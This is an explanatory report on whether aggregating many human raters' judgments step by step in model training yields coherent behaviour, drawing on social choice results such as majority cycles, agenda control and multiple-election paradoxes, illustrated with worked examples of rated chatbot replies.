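# Whether combining many raters' judgments step by step yields coherent model behaviour

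## What it means to combine raters' judgments step by step

After a large language model has learned to predict text, its developers use human judgments to shape its behaviour. They show raters (also called annotators, labellers or evaluators) samples of the model's output, ask which are better, and adjust the model toward the ones they prefer. Raters disagree, so every such method has to combine their judgments somewhere. Whole-output aggregation combines judgments of complete responses or conversations. Stepwise aggregation combines judgments separately at each step, where a step may be the next word, the next reply in a conversation or the next claim to accept. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, gives reasons to doubt that a model that follows the group step by step will be consistent, even if every rater is.

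Suppose a user is about to leave a salaried job to open a bakery and asks a chatbot for advice. The reply will have three sentences, on savings, health insurance and family life, and each can encourage or warn. Three raters agree that a good reply contains exactly one warning, because they want to avoid both the flattery of giving none and the lecture of giving two. They disagree about which sentence should give the warning.

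| | Savings | Insurance | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | warn | encourage | encourage |
| Rater 2 | encourage | warn | encourage |
| Rater 3 | encourage | encourage | warn |
| Majority | encourage | encourage | encourage |

At every sentence, two of the three raters vote for encouragement, so the majority's reply contains no warning. None of the raters would have written that reply, and each would have preferred either of the other two raters' drafts.

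The pattern comes from the study of elections. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) is about voters who fill several offices on one ballot. If three voters each pick Democrats for two of three offices, and each makes the exception for a different office, Democrats win all three, a slate nobody chose. In a real case from the paper, no voter was on the winning side of all 28 propositions on California's 1990 ballot. Brams and colleagues note that a slate that is nobody's first choice may still be acceptable to most voters. The bakery reply is worse only because of the added assumption that all three raters dislike a reply with no warning.

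### Tokens, turns, policies and scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, represent this process as a tree in which each branch adds a token and each path from the root to a leaf is a complete text. A turn is a larger unit, one whole response in a conversation. At either scale, the model follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token or response in every situation. A reward model is a separate model, trained on raters' comparisons, that assigns a single score to a response to a given prompt.

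In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training pipeline, developers sample several responses from the model to each of many prompts. Raters compare the responses to each prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores responses, to these comparisons, so that the gap between two responses' scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. Finally, they train the original model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

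*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a pipeline in which raters' judgments need to be combined only when more than one rater has judged the same output. Some newer methods skip training a separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they learn from the same kind of data.

### Where the judgments meet

The bakery example belongs to the least common of three easily confused arrangements, in which live votes choose each step as the text grows. *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) models such a system for communities drafting a shared constitution. Members propose paragraphs and approve or disapprove of each one. Under one family of rules, a paragraph enters the document when approval outweighs disapproval, with votes weighted so that a member who votes on many paragraphs has no more say than one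 who votes on few. The paper measures a member's satisfaction as the share of her votes that the document matches, and proves that these rules maximise members' total satisfaction.

By that measure, the version of the bakery reply without a warning scores highest. Each rater gets her way on two sentences out of three, for a total of 2. Any one rater's own draft gives its author 1 and the other two raters 1/3 each, for a total of 5/3. The measure scores each sentence separately, so it leaves out the raters' shared wish for one warning somewhere in the reply. It suits raters with separable preferences, meaning that what they prefer on one question doesn't depend on what the group decides on the others. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* states that raters' preferences are often not separable even across broad criteria, since a very helpful response may carry some risk of harm.

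Blair and Larson apply the idea to individual tokens. Each participant is represented by a policy, such as a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and every choice of token is a public decision among these policies. Their algorithms look ahead along the tree of possible token sequences instead of only tallying votes at each token. One of them first computes a probability for every complete statement, then derives the token choices from those probabilities.

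With step labels, raters again judge single steps, but the labels become training data for one shared score, and no rater's vote directly decides what the finished model writes next. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), raters marked each step of a solution negative, neutral (correct and reasonable) or positive (correct and also progress toward the solution). The first phase came close to live choice, because each solution continued from a randomly selected step that the rater had marked positive, or from a neutral one if there were no positive ones. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were each reasonable but made almost no progress. This shows a risk of approving text piece by piece, but it doesn't depend on disagreement between raters, since one rater working alone could produce the same result. For the second phase, the researchers generated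 whole solutions in advance and had raters stop at the first negative step. Human step labels are also expensive, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes automated and hybrid labelling as alternatives.

Developers mostly ask raters to compare complete responses, then fit one score to the comparisons, rather than using either of the methods above. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on current methods, reports that raters normally judge only the reply to the final prompt in a conversation, and that developers have explored token-level feedback much less. Where raters do judge every reply, the conversation usually continues from the answer the rater chose, so the rater's choices partly steer it from turn to turn.

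Often only one rater judges each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and had only one of them label most comparisons to save money. Pairs of these raters agreed about 73% of the time, so a second rater would have given a different answer in roughly a quarter of cases. The practice has continued, and *ResponseRank* (2025) imitated typical data collection by taking a dataset with four labels per comparison and keeping one at random. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison, so it had to drop most of one dataset. Few datasets preserve several raters' labels on the same item, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026); in PRISM, a well-known collection of rated conversations, no two people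 judge the same item.

One exception is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), in which three to five raters judged each pair of responses independently. The researchers kept the three labels that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those were far apart, which removed much of the disagreement before training began. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI raters is unknown for the latest advanced models. Coyne finds that published pipelines differ strikingly in how they choose raters and combine their judgments.

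Still, the typical published pipeline combines raters' judgments by fitting a score to them, without holding a vote. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts this with an election, where voters all judge the same short list of candidates and the result is a winner. In the pipeline, a rater sees a few responses, each response reaches a few raters, and the resulting score must also cover responses nobody has looked at. Fitting the score therefore amounts to a hidden voting rule. This affects which kind of incoherence to look for, because a reward model gives each response a number and so puts any set of responses in a consistent order, even when the majority preferences behind it form a cycle.

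### Five tests of coherence

In this report, a procedure for combining raters' judgments is coherent if its results pass five tests.

1. No cycles. A majority prefers a short answer to a detailed one, a majority prefers the detailed one to a bulleted list, and a majority prefers the list to the short answer; this is a majority cycle, and it fails the test.
2. No contradictions. A group fails if it accepts that a medicine is safe for all adults, accepts that the user is an adult, and denies that the medicine is safe for the user.
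3. No dependence on order. A group that settles tone before length ends up with a long, warm reply, and would have ended up with a curt one had it settled length first.
4. No abandoned plans. A group opens an answer by promising a full derivation and votes halfway through to skip it, although it has learned nothing new in between.
5. No result that every rater ranks below an available alternative. The bakery reply fails here.

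A procedure can pass some of these tests and fail others. The bakery reply passes the third test, because counting the votes on insurance before those on savings changes nothing, but it fails the fifth. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* lists this failure among the known results of voting issue by issue, along with winners that would lose a head-to-head vote against every other option. Dai and Fleisig restate the fifth test for reward models. If every rater prefers one response to another, the first should get the higher score, even for raters and responses absent from the training data.

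The tests also leave out much that people reasonably object to. A model that copied one consistent rater in everything would pass all five and ignore everybody else. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting over labels can under-represent some social groups, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority. Giving the minority's raters more weight may answer these complaints about fairness, but it does not in itself prevent cycles or contradictions. Blandness is a separate complaint. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual way of fitting a score favours broadly acceptable responses, and that critics of the corresponding voting rule think it rewards the bland over the distinctive. A model that always gives the same inoffensive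 answer is still coherent, even if it is dull.

Some inconsistency is already present in individual raters' judgments, so combining them is not its cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases where the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to closely similar prompts and responses, and found that such cases were routine for the typical rater in two datasets. The paradoxes of social choice are a different problem, troubling because they arise even when every individual is perfectly consistent.

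How much these paradoxes should trouble a developer depends partly on the raters' role. Coyne separates three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or have some authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT in the first way, as a model aligned to the researchers' own preferences through the raters. On that view, disagreement among raters is noise around a single opinion, and combining their judgments is a way to estimate it. If the raters instead speak for a public that really is divided, there may be no single opinion to recover, and the paradoxes apply in full.

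### The answer from social choice theory

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for bringing voting theory into AI training in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. In their introduction, they ask whether feedback from diverse people will "result in inconsistent system behavior". They grant that naively combining preferences can produce cycles, and that naively combining judgments can produce logically inconsistent conclusions. They answer that social choice theory, the field that found these problems, also has the tools for thinking about them and preventing them.

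In one example from the paper, twenty-three voters rank three options, and the majorities form a cycle. Three standard voting methods each turn these ballots into a ranking without a cycle, but each puts a different option first, so the choice of method decides the winner. The Borda count, which awards points by position, gives C, B, A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, gives A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, gives B, C, A.

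Also, no method keeps every attractive property. Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn any collection of individual rankings into one complete and transitive ranking. It shows that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and decides between A and B using only how people rank A against B, then one voter must dictate the result. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that the second condition should be relaxed so that preferences about other options count.

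Their practical proposals add an explicit vote to the standard pipeline, which has none. Developers could have a jury, rather than a single rater, rank each set of responses, then merge the rankings with a chosen voting method before fitting a reward model. They could also train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, and combine the predictions for a representative sample. Or the system could skip this training and instead generate many candidate responses to each prompt, simulate a panel's vote on them and return the winner.

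In all of these, the options are complete responses to one prompt. This would have kept the bakery owner from getting a draft that all three raters rank below another available draft, since any method that respects unanimity would reject it. But a conversation is a series of replies, so voting on each reply in turn is still voting step by step, even if each vote is sound. The paper acknowledges that treating responses as the options does not settle how to generalise beyond a single prompt.

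## Majority cycles and the influence of voting order

Step-by-step voting can go wrong even on a single prompt, because a panel that compares replies two at a time is making a sequence of decisions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key, and the model drafts three replies: a full answer (A), an answer with caveats about who owns the cabinet (B) and a refusal (C). Rater 1 prefers less guarded replies, so ranks them A, B, C. Rater 2 wants the caveats and prefers a refusal to an answer without them, so ranks them B, C, A. Rater 3 thinks the model should refuse, but that if it does answer, caveats only waste the reader's time, so ranks them C, A, B.

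| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, also known as a Condorcet cycle. The panel has no Condorcet winner, meaning a reply that beats each of the others in a two-way vote. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that a cycle always involves at least three different majorities with no member in common, so a group's preferences can be cyclic even when all the raters' own rankings are consistent, as they are here.

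Now let the panel vote on one pair first, then put the winner against the remaining reply. It can do this in three ways.

| First vote | Winner | Enters last | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C | C |
| B against C | B | A | A |
| C against A | C | B | B |

The reply that enters last wins in all three rows. In a three-way cycle, each reply beats one rival and loses to the other, so the winner of the first vote always loses the second. Whoever picks the opening pair therefore determines the result, even though the raters' opinions are the same in every row.

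### A reply that every rater ranks below another

Each of those results is some rater's favourite, but with a fourth reply the panel can do worse. Reply D is the same refusal as C with a lecture on burglary added. All three raters place D immediately below C, so their rankings become ABCD, BCDA and CDAB, a pattern that Miller also uses. The panel takes the replies in the order C, B, A, D.

1. C against B: raters 1 and 2 choose B.
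2. B against A: raters 1 and 3 choose A.
3. A against D: raters 2 and 3 choose D.

The panel settles on the lecture, although all three raters prefer the plain refusal. They eliminated the refusal in the first vote, before D came up, so they never voted on the one comparison they agree about. The result fails the fifth test of coherence even though each rater chose the reply she preferred at every vote.

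Swapping the first two replies makes no difference, which leaves twelve distinct orders. Five of them select B, three select A, three select C and one selects D, the lecture. A panel that chose its order at random would select the lecture about 8% of the time. Someone who knew the rankings and controlled the order could get the lecture every time, without having to search for the right order. D beats A, A beats B and B beats C, so they would put B against C first, then the winner against A, and then the winner of that vote against D.

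### Two ways to run the votes

Legislatures call this the amendment procedure. Members vote between the first two options on a list, the winner faces the third, and so on to the end. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists the US Congress and the parliaments of the United Kingdom, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland among the procedure's users. Many other European parliaments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, use the successive procedure. The chamber considers one option at a time, stopping if it adopts the option and otherwise eliminating it and considering the next. In the formal version, members adopt an option only if a majority prefers it to every option still to come.

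The amendment and successive procedures both have rough counterparts in model development. A developer who repeatedly tests a new version of a model against the current one, and keeps whichever the raters prefer, is using the amendment procedure. A panel that reads one draft at a time, and either accepts it or asks for another, is using something close to the successive procedure.

The choice between the two procedures matters even when there is no cycle. A Condorcet winner wins in any order under the amendment procedure, because it beats every option it is compared with, but it can lose under the successive procedure. Bredereck and colleagues give an example with three voters who rank the options ABC, BAC and CAB. A beats both B and C head to head. But if the group votes on A first, it rejects A because only one voter prefers it to both other options, and B then beats C. Under the successive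 procedure, a Condorcet winner is sure to win only if it is one of the last two options on the list.

### How far the order can carry a panel

Arrow's theorem explains why small repairs won't remove the problem. Pairwise majority voting meets both of the theorem's conditions and has no dictator, so it must sometimes produce a majority cycle instead of a transitive ranking.

Cycles can arise from many different arrangements of opinion. Miller presents McGarvey's theorem of 1953, which states that any pattern of pairwise victories can come from a group of voters with consistent rankings. The proof constructs such a group by adding two voters for every pair where X is to beat Y. Both voters rank X above Y, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. This takes m(m−1) voters for m options, and a later construction needs at most m+2.

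Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*, identified which options someone who controls the voting order can make win when voters simply back the option they prefer in each vote. Under the amendment procedure, an option can win in some order if and only if it belongs to the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of this set, and the order doesn't affect the result. In the four-reply example, the majorities run in a circle through all four replies, so the set contains all of them and any of them, including the lecture, can win in some order.

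A finite list of options limits the damage a cycle can do, but replies can vary by degrees in length, warmth, caution and much else. McKelvey (1976) studied options of this kind in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. He treated options as points in a space and assumed that each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. He proved that either some point survives every majority vote, or the whole space forms one cycle, in which case a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. A surviving point is rare in two or more dimensions, because every line through it must have at least half of the ideal points on each side, counting points on the line toward both sides.

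Three raters are enough for this to happen. In this example, a chatbot has two dials, length and warmth, each running from −100 to 100, with 0 for its present style. Rater 1's ideal is (0, 0). Rater 2 wants longer replies, at (40, 0), and rater 3 wants warmer ones, at (0, 40). The dials start at (10, 10), roughly in the middle of the three ideals.

| Vote | Current setting | Proposal | In favour |
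|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 10) | (29, 29) | Raters 2 and 3 |
| 2 | (29, 29) | (29, −28) | Raters 1 and 2 |
| 3 | (29, −28) | (−28, −28) | Raters 1 and 3 |
| 4 | (−28, −28) | (67, 67) | Raters 2 and 3 |

Each proposal nearly mirrors the current setting across the line joining two raters' ideals, but is slightly closer to both ideals. Those two raters vote for it, and the third is left worse off. After four votes, the setting has moved from 14 to 95 units away from rater 1's ideal, and from 32 to 72 units away from each of the other two raters' ideals. All three would now vote to return to the starting point, which completes the cycle.

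The result also holds when raters don't measure distance in this way. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) replaces that assumption with the weaker assumptions that preferences vary continuously and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Chains of majority votes can then generally reach virtually any point, including points that everyone ranks below some alternative.

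But the theorem describes what a well-chosen agenda could do, and a typical agenda does much less. The four proposals above pass only because someone designed them with exact knowledge of the raters' ideal points. Steering a group toward the middle of its members' ideal points is much easier than steering it away, so a few plausible proposals will usually leave the group near the centre.

### Raters who look ahead

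All of these voters are sincere, in the technical sense that they compare the two options in front of them and ignore what comes next. Strategic voters, also called sophisticated voters, work out where each choice will lead and vote on that basis. In the four-reply example, strategic voting keeps the panel from choosing D, the lecture. Suppose the raters know the order C, B, A, D and each other's rankings. In the last vote, A would lose to D, whereas B would beat it. The second vote, nominally between B and A, therefore decides between B and D. Rater 1 votes for B over A, her favourite, to keep D from winning, and the panel chooses B.

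The successive procedure offers less protection. If the order is D, A, B, C, the raters first decide whether to accept D. They can foresee that B would beat C in the last vote and that A would beat B in the vote before it, so rejecting D means getting A. Raters 2 and 3 prefer D to A, so they knowingly accept D, the lecture.

This contrast is general. In *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, Barberà and Gerber (2017) prove that, with strategic voters, an agenda setter can obtain anything under the successive procedure that she can obtain under the amendment procedure, but not always the reverse. With simple majorities, the successive procedure can still reach the whole top cycle. The amendment procedure reaches a narrower set, which Banks described in 1985 and which excludes D in the four-reply example. Each procedure is immune to reordering exactly when a Condorcet winner exists.

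Barberà and Gerber also ask whether a different threshold, such as two-thirds of the votes, would reduce the influence of voting order. They find that simple majority makes order irrelevant for the largest range of preferences. When order does matter, no single threshold always gives the agenda setter the least influence over the outcome.

In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) found that the agenda has more influence, even with strategic voting, when every type of agenda found in common parliamentary practice is allowed. They objected that earlier work had considered only amendment agendas, while Congress often uses others. Political scientists had for a while concluded from that work that an agenda setter has less power when voters look ahead.

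Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, challenge a different assumption, that the agenda setter must announce the whole list in advance. Their opening example has the same rankings as the four-reply case, with different labels. The agenda setter likes D best, then A, then B, then C, and the panel starts with C as the default. If she must fix her proposals beforehand, strategic voters can keep her from getting D, because C beats both D and A, and A is the only reply that D beats. The best she can get is A.

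Suppose she now chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote, over three rounds. In each round she proposes her favourite among the replies that beat the current default, which gives B, then A, then D. Strategic voters would still accept B in the first round. If they accept it, they will end up with D. If they refuse it, she can use the two remaining rounds to move them from C to B and then from B to A. A majority prefers D to A, so B passes. The same reasoning leads them to accept A in the second round, and D wins the third, even though every voter prefers C, the original default, to D.

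Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the agenda setter gets her favourite from any starting point if and only if, for every option except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer to it. In the standard model, where options are points in a space, this condition almost surely holds when the space has three or more dimensions. The proof assumes a known final round, and Ali and colleagues cite work showing that her power shrinks severely when the group can reconsider without limit.

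A rater who sees one comparison without knowing what the next will be has little choice but to be sincere, so the results of Miller and McKelvey apply to her better than those on strategic voting. The idea of an agenda setter applies less well, because a computer can sample replies and show them in arbitrary order without anyone trying to steer the result. The result may still depend on that order, and therefore on chance.

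A Condorcet winner guards against the influence of voting order, but *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) shows that it can leave a committee open to early intervention by an interest group. The committee in the paper chooses repeatedly from the same policies and learns about each one only by trying it. Suppose it would choose policy 2 first and then policy 1 twice, but a group that favours policy 1 forces it through in the first round. If a Condorcet winner exists at every stage, policy 2 still beats every other untried policy, so the next choice must be policy 1 or policy 2, and the group can't lose by having intervened. Without that guarantee, the early trial might lead the committee to a third policy. Anesi and Yu prove that any such committee is open either to manipulation through voting order or to this kind of intervention. The result concerns who has influence, and a perfectly coherent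 panel could still have this weakness. It matters for raters only where early choices affect what they later learn.

### The flying club and the laboratory

Theorems about what an agenda could achieve don't show that anyone has achieved it. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes the classic attempt, which took place in a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine were members with preferences of their own and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

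A meeting can't vote on every pair of a few hundred options, so it has to sort them into sets and choose between the sets. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, treat this sorting as a major determinant of what a group chooses, with an effect systematic enough to model mathematically. The filing-cabinet panel shows how sorting can affect the outcome if each rater backs whichever set contains her favourite reply.

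| Opening question | Majority | Then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or refuse? | Answer (raters 1 and 2) | A beats B | A |
| Full answer, or something more guarded? | More guarded (raters 2 and 3) | B beats C | B |
| Add caveats, or take a clear line either way? | Clear line (raters 1 and 3) | C beats A | C |

All three would look innocent as the first question on a labelling form.

Levine and Plott supported their theory with the club's decision and several series of experiments, and concluded that within a range of circumstances one can control a group's decision through the agenda alone. They said nobody yet knew the limits of that range. The club is a single case, and its agenda came from people who had a theory of how to influence the decision. It demonstrates that agenda control is possible, but provides little evidence about how often it happens by accident.

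In later laboratory work, Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, compared committees under simple majority rule with committees under a closed rule, which restricts amendments. In all cases the committees chose fairly close to the core, the set of options that no coalition with the power to replace them would want to replace. So groups tend to find a stable option when their rules provide one, but changing the rules can change which options are stable. Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, found that a designer who controlled subcommittees, chairs and voting rules could move the group's decision in her own favour. The core again predicted the choice, and the participants thought the arrangement fair. That last finding is a little worrying because it suggests that raters might not notice or object to a biased procedure.

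Order can also matter for reasons unrelated to cycles. In an experiment reported in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals, even when a chair set the order to suit herself, and they did little to punish her for it. Such trading depends on members being able to return favours, which raters who work separately can't do.

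### How often real preferences cycle

Bredereck and colleagues looked for agenda control in real data and found very little. Computational difficulty does not prevent it, since they give fast algorithms that take everyone's rankings and a preferred option, and either produce an order in which that option wins or establish that there is none. They ran these algorithms on PrefLib, a public library of real-world rankings contributed by research groups, using the 136 datasets with complete rankings and an odd number of voters. Of these, 56 had three options, 52 had four, and most of the rest had between 14 and 242.

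For each set they computed what share of the losing options could have won in some other order.

| Average share of losing options that could have won | Amendment procedure | Successive procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Sets with up to four options | 0% | 15.7% |
| Sets with five or more options | 3.4% | 9.9% |

The zero means that all 108 sets with three or four options had a Condorcet winner, since otherwise some reordering would have changed the result of the amendment procedure. The successive procedure did worse because it can drop a Condorcet winner that comes up early. Bredereck and colleagues conclude that successful agenda control is typically impossible in practice. Strategic voting may also be uncommon. They mention a study of the Norwegian parliament, which uses the successive procedure, that found very few cases of members gaining by voting against their true preferences.

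The usual explanation for results like these is that people's preferences share a structure. Suppose the options lie along one line that everyone agrees on, say from permissive to cautious, and each person likes options less the further they lie from her favourite on either side. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The filing-cabinet panel cycles only because rater 3, who wants a refusal, puts the answer with caveats last, although it is the middle option. If she ranked the replies C, B, A instead, B would win both of its comparisons and would be chosen in any voting order.

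Even without such structure, cycles among three options are uncommon. If three raters ranked three replies at random, they would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 5.6%. But with random rankings, the chance of having no Condorcet winner approaches 100% as options are added. In practice, people's rankings are far from random, which protects large sets of options from this problem.

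### Whether free text resembles those data

PrefLib's rankings don't include judgments of chatbot replies or, as Bredereck and colleagues acknowledge, votes from parliaments. But there are decent reasons to expect judgments of some replies to follow the same pattern. A developer typically shows raters only a few drafts for each prompt. Often one draft is correct and another is wrong, and nearly everyone will agree about that. Where the drafts differ mainly in caution, most raters probably have a favourite level and dislike drafts that are more or less cautious than that.

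Most drafts differ in more than one way, however, and two differences are enough to break the pattern. In an example adapted from Miller, replies can be detailed or brief, and warm or neutral. Rater 1 wants detail and warmth. Rater 2 wants detail but cares more about a neutral tone, and rater 3 wants warmth but cares more about brevity. A majority favours detail and a majority favours warmth. Yet raters 2 and 3 both prefer the brief, neutral reply to the detailed, warm one, because it gives each of them what she cares about most. The four combinations therefore form a cycle, even though none of the raters has odd tastes and their preferences about length and tone are separable. Where the value of one choice depends on another, the order of decisions can matter for further reasons.

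The chance of at least one vote without a Condorcet winner also grows with the number of votes. If each vote had a 1% chance of having no Condorcet winner, independently of the others, a sequence of a hundred votes would have about a 63% chance of including at least one such vote.

A more important difference is where the options come from. The voters in PrefLib ranked fixed lists, whereas in model development the next candidate is often new and built to beat the current one. A developer who tests version after version against the reigning model, and keeps each winner, is searching a very large space for proposals that a majority will accept, as McKelvey's agenda setter does. The model can drift even if the developer has no particular destination in mind. For a handful of existing drafts, the evidence from Bredereck and colleagues is probably the better guide, and one vote on those drafts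 is unlikely to run into a cycle. That evidence is much less reassuring for an open-ended series of improvements, each approved by a majority over the last. A developer could guard against drift by occasionally comparing the newest version with much earlier ones, which the amendment procedure never does. If an old version wins, the majority's preferences form a cycle, and the developer needs some other way to choose, such as a single score fitted to all the comparisons or a random draw like a maximal lottery.

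## Choices whose value depends on other choices

A panel that compares finished drafts can only choose a reply that already exists. Voting on the parts gives it more options, since three yes-or-no decisions about what to include can produce eight different replies. But a rater may not know whether she wants one part until she knows what the others will be.

A rater has separable preferences if her ranking of the options for each part of a reply never depends on how the other parts are settled. In the formal definition, (a, u) is a reply that settles one part as a and all the other parts as u. Her preferences are separable if, for every part, whenever she ranks (a, u) above (b, u), she also ranks (a, w) above (b, w) for any other way w of settling the rest. For instance, if she wants an example in a reply with no warning, she must also want it in a reply with a warning.

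Of the 40,320 ways to rank eight replies without ties, only 384, a little under 1%, are separable. But people don't rank replies at random, and some features of a text are nearly separable. For example, someone who wants drug names spelled correctly will want that whatever the next paragraph contains.

The value of a sentence depends on the other sentences in the reply. Suppose a reply opens with the claim that ibuprofen is safe for most adults. A second sentence listing the exceptions is then valuable, perhaps essential. If the opening had already listed the exceptions, the same second sentence would be repetitive, and if the opening had refused to discuss medicines, it would be baffling. *Combinatorial Voting* (Ahn and Oliveros, 2010) calls two items complements when each makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when each makes the other less valuable.

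Unrelated sentences in a reply can still affect each other's value, because each one makes the reply longer. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011), in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, model voters who care about the total cost of the proposals on a ballot. They show that this concern alone makes preferences nonseparable, meaning that a voter's preference on one proposal can depend on which others pass. A rater who dislikes long replies is in much the same position, with length in place of cost.

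### Three items, of which each rater wants two

A user asks a chatbot whether to co-sign a friend's loan. The reply will explain how co-signing works, and it can add a warning about the risk, an example of someone who had to pay, and an opinion on whether to sign. Each rater wants exactly two of these additions and thinks all three would bury the explanation.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst of all eight |
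|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | warning, example | warning, opinion | example, opinion | all three |
| Rater 2 | warning, opinion | example, opinion | warning, example | all three |
| Rater 3 | example, opinion | warning, example | warning, opinion | all three |

Replies with one item or none come between the third and last places.

If the raters vote on the three items at the same time, and each supports the items in her favourite reply, every item gets two votes out of three. The panel then includes all three items, which produces the reply that every rater ranks last. In the bakery example, the raters considered some other replies worse than the one the panel produced.

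Kavner, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty*, give an example with this structure and credit it to Lacy and Niou's *A Problem with Referendums* (2000). Lacy and Niou found that majority voting on several linked questions can fail to select a Condorcet winner, or can select a combination that every voter ranks last. They also report a real paradox of this kind from an Internet vote.

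Ballot records give some idea of how odd the combinations can be, although they don't show how voters ranked them. Brams and colleagues studied three environmental bond measures on California's 1990 ballot. Voters in Los Angeles County approved the first and third but rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6% of them had chosen. About 26% had voted for all three and 25% for none.

Brams and colleagues also prove that majority cycles are a special case of their paradox. The filing-cabinet panel can be treated as voting on whether A is better than B, whether B is better than C, and whether C is better than A. A majority answers yes to each question, but no rater with a consistent ranking could answer yes to all three. So every majority cycle yields a combination of answers that nobody gave. With four or more options, the paradox can also occur without a cycle, so ruling out cycles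 would not be enough to prevent it.

### Showing raters the earlier results

An obvious remedy is to vote on one item at a time and announce each result before the next vote. Each rater might then pick her favourite among the replies still possible and vote for the current item if that reply contains it. This is optimistic, because later votes may rule that reply out. Conitzer, Lang and Xia (2009), in *How Hard Is It to Control Sequential Elections Via the Agenda?*, cite experiments by Plott and Levine as evidence that most voters behave this way.

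If the panel votes on the warning first, raters 1 and 2 vote to include it. This rules out rater 3's favourite reply. Of the remaining replies, she likes the warning with the example best, so she and rater 1 vote for the example. All three then reject the opinion, because adding it would give them the reply they like least.

| First item | Who includes it | Who then decides its companion | Final reply |
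|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Raters 1 and 2 | Rater 3 | Warning, example |
| Example | Raters 1 and 3 | Rater 2 | Example, opinion |
| Opinion | Raters 2 and 3 | Rater 1 | Warning, opinion |

The panel avoids the worst reply in every case, but whoever chooses the first item also chooses which two appear. The order of the other two makes no difference here.

The three pairs form a majority cycle, but the order would matter even without one. If rater 2 swapped her second and third choices, the reply with the warning and the example would be a Condorcet winner. The panel would select that reply if it started with the warning or the example. If it started with the opinion, raters 2 and 3 would still vote to include it, which would rule out the Condorcet winner before the panel had considered the warning or the example. The amendment procedure would select the Condorcet winner in any order.

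Lacy and Niou prove that voting in sequence never selects a Condorcet loser (an option that loses to every other option head to head) or an option that everyone ranks last. Xia, Lang and Ying, in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, explain that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it comes entirely from the last vote, when the voters know all the other results and choose between two complete outcomes. The winner is therefore only guaranteed to have beaten one alternative, out of seven when there are three items and 1,023 when there are ten.

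In one example with three voters and three issues, the sequential winner loses to six of the seven alternatives. The first voter votes for item A hoping to also get B but not C, while the second votes for A hoping to also get C but not B. The third voter doesn't want A at all. A passes, and the group then adds both B and C. All three voters would have preferred any of the four outcomes without A to this result.

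### When voting in sequence is well defined

Xia, Lang and Ying also identify a condition under which voters can answer every question truthfully without guessing what the group will do next. There must be an order of the issues, the same for all voters, in which each voter's preference on an issue depends only on earlier issues. This is much weaker than separability, which requires the condition to hold for every order. Under the weaker condition, a group that takes the issues in the shared order and decides each by majority will find a Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

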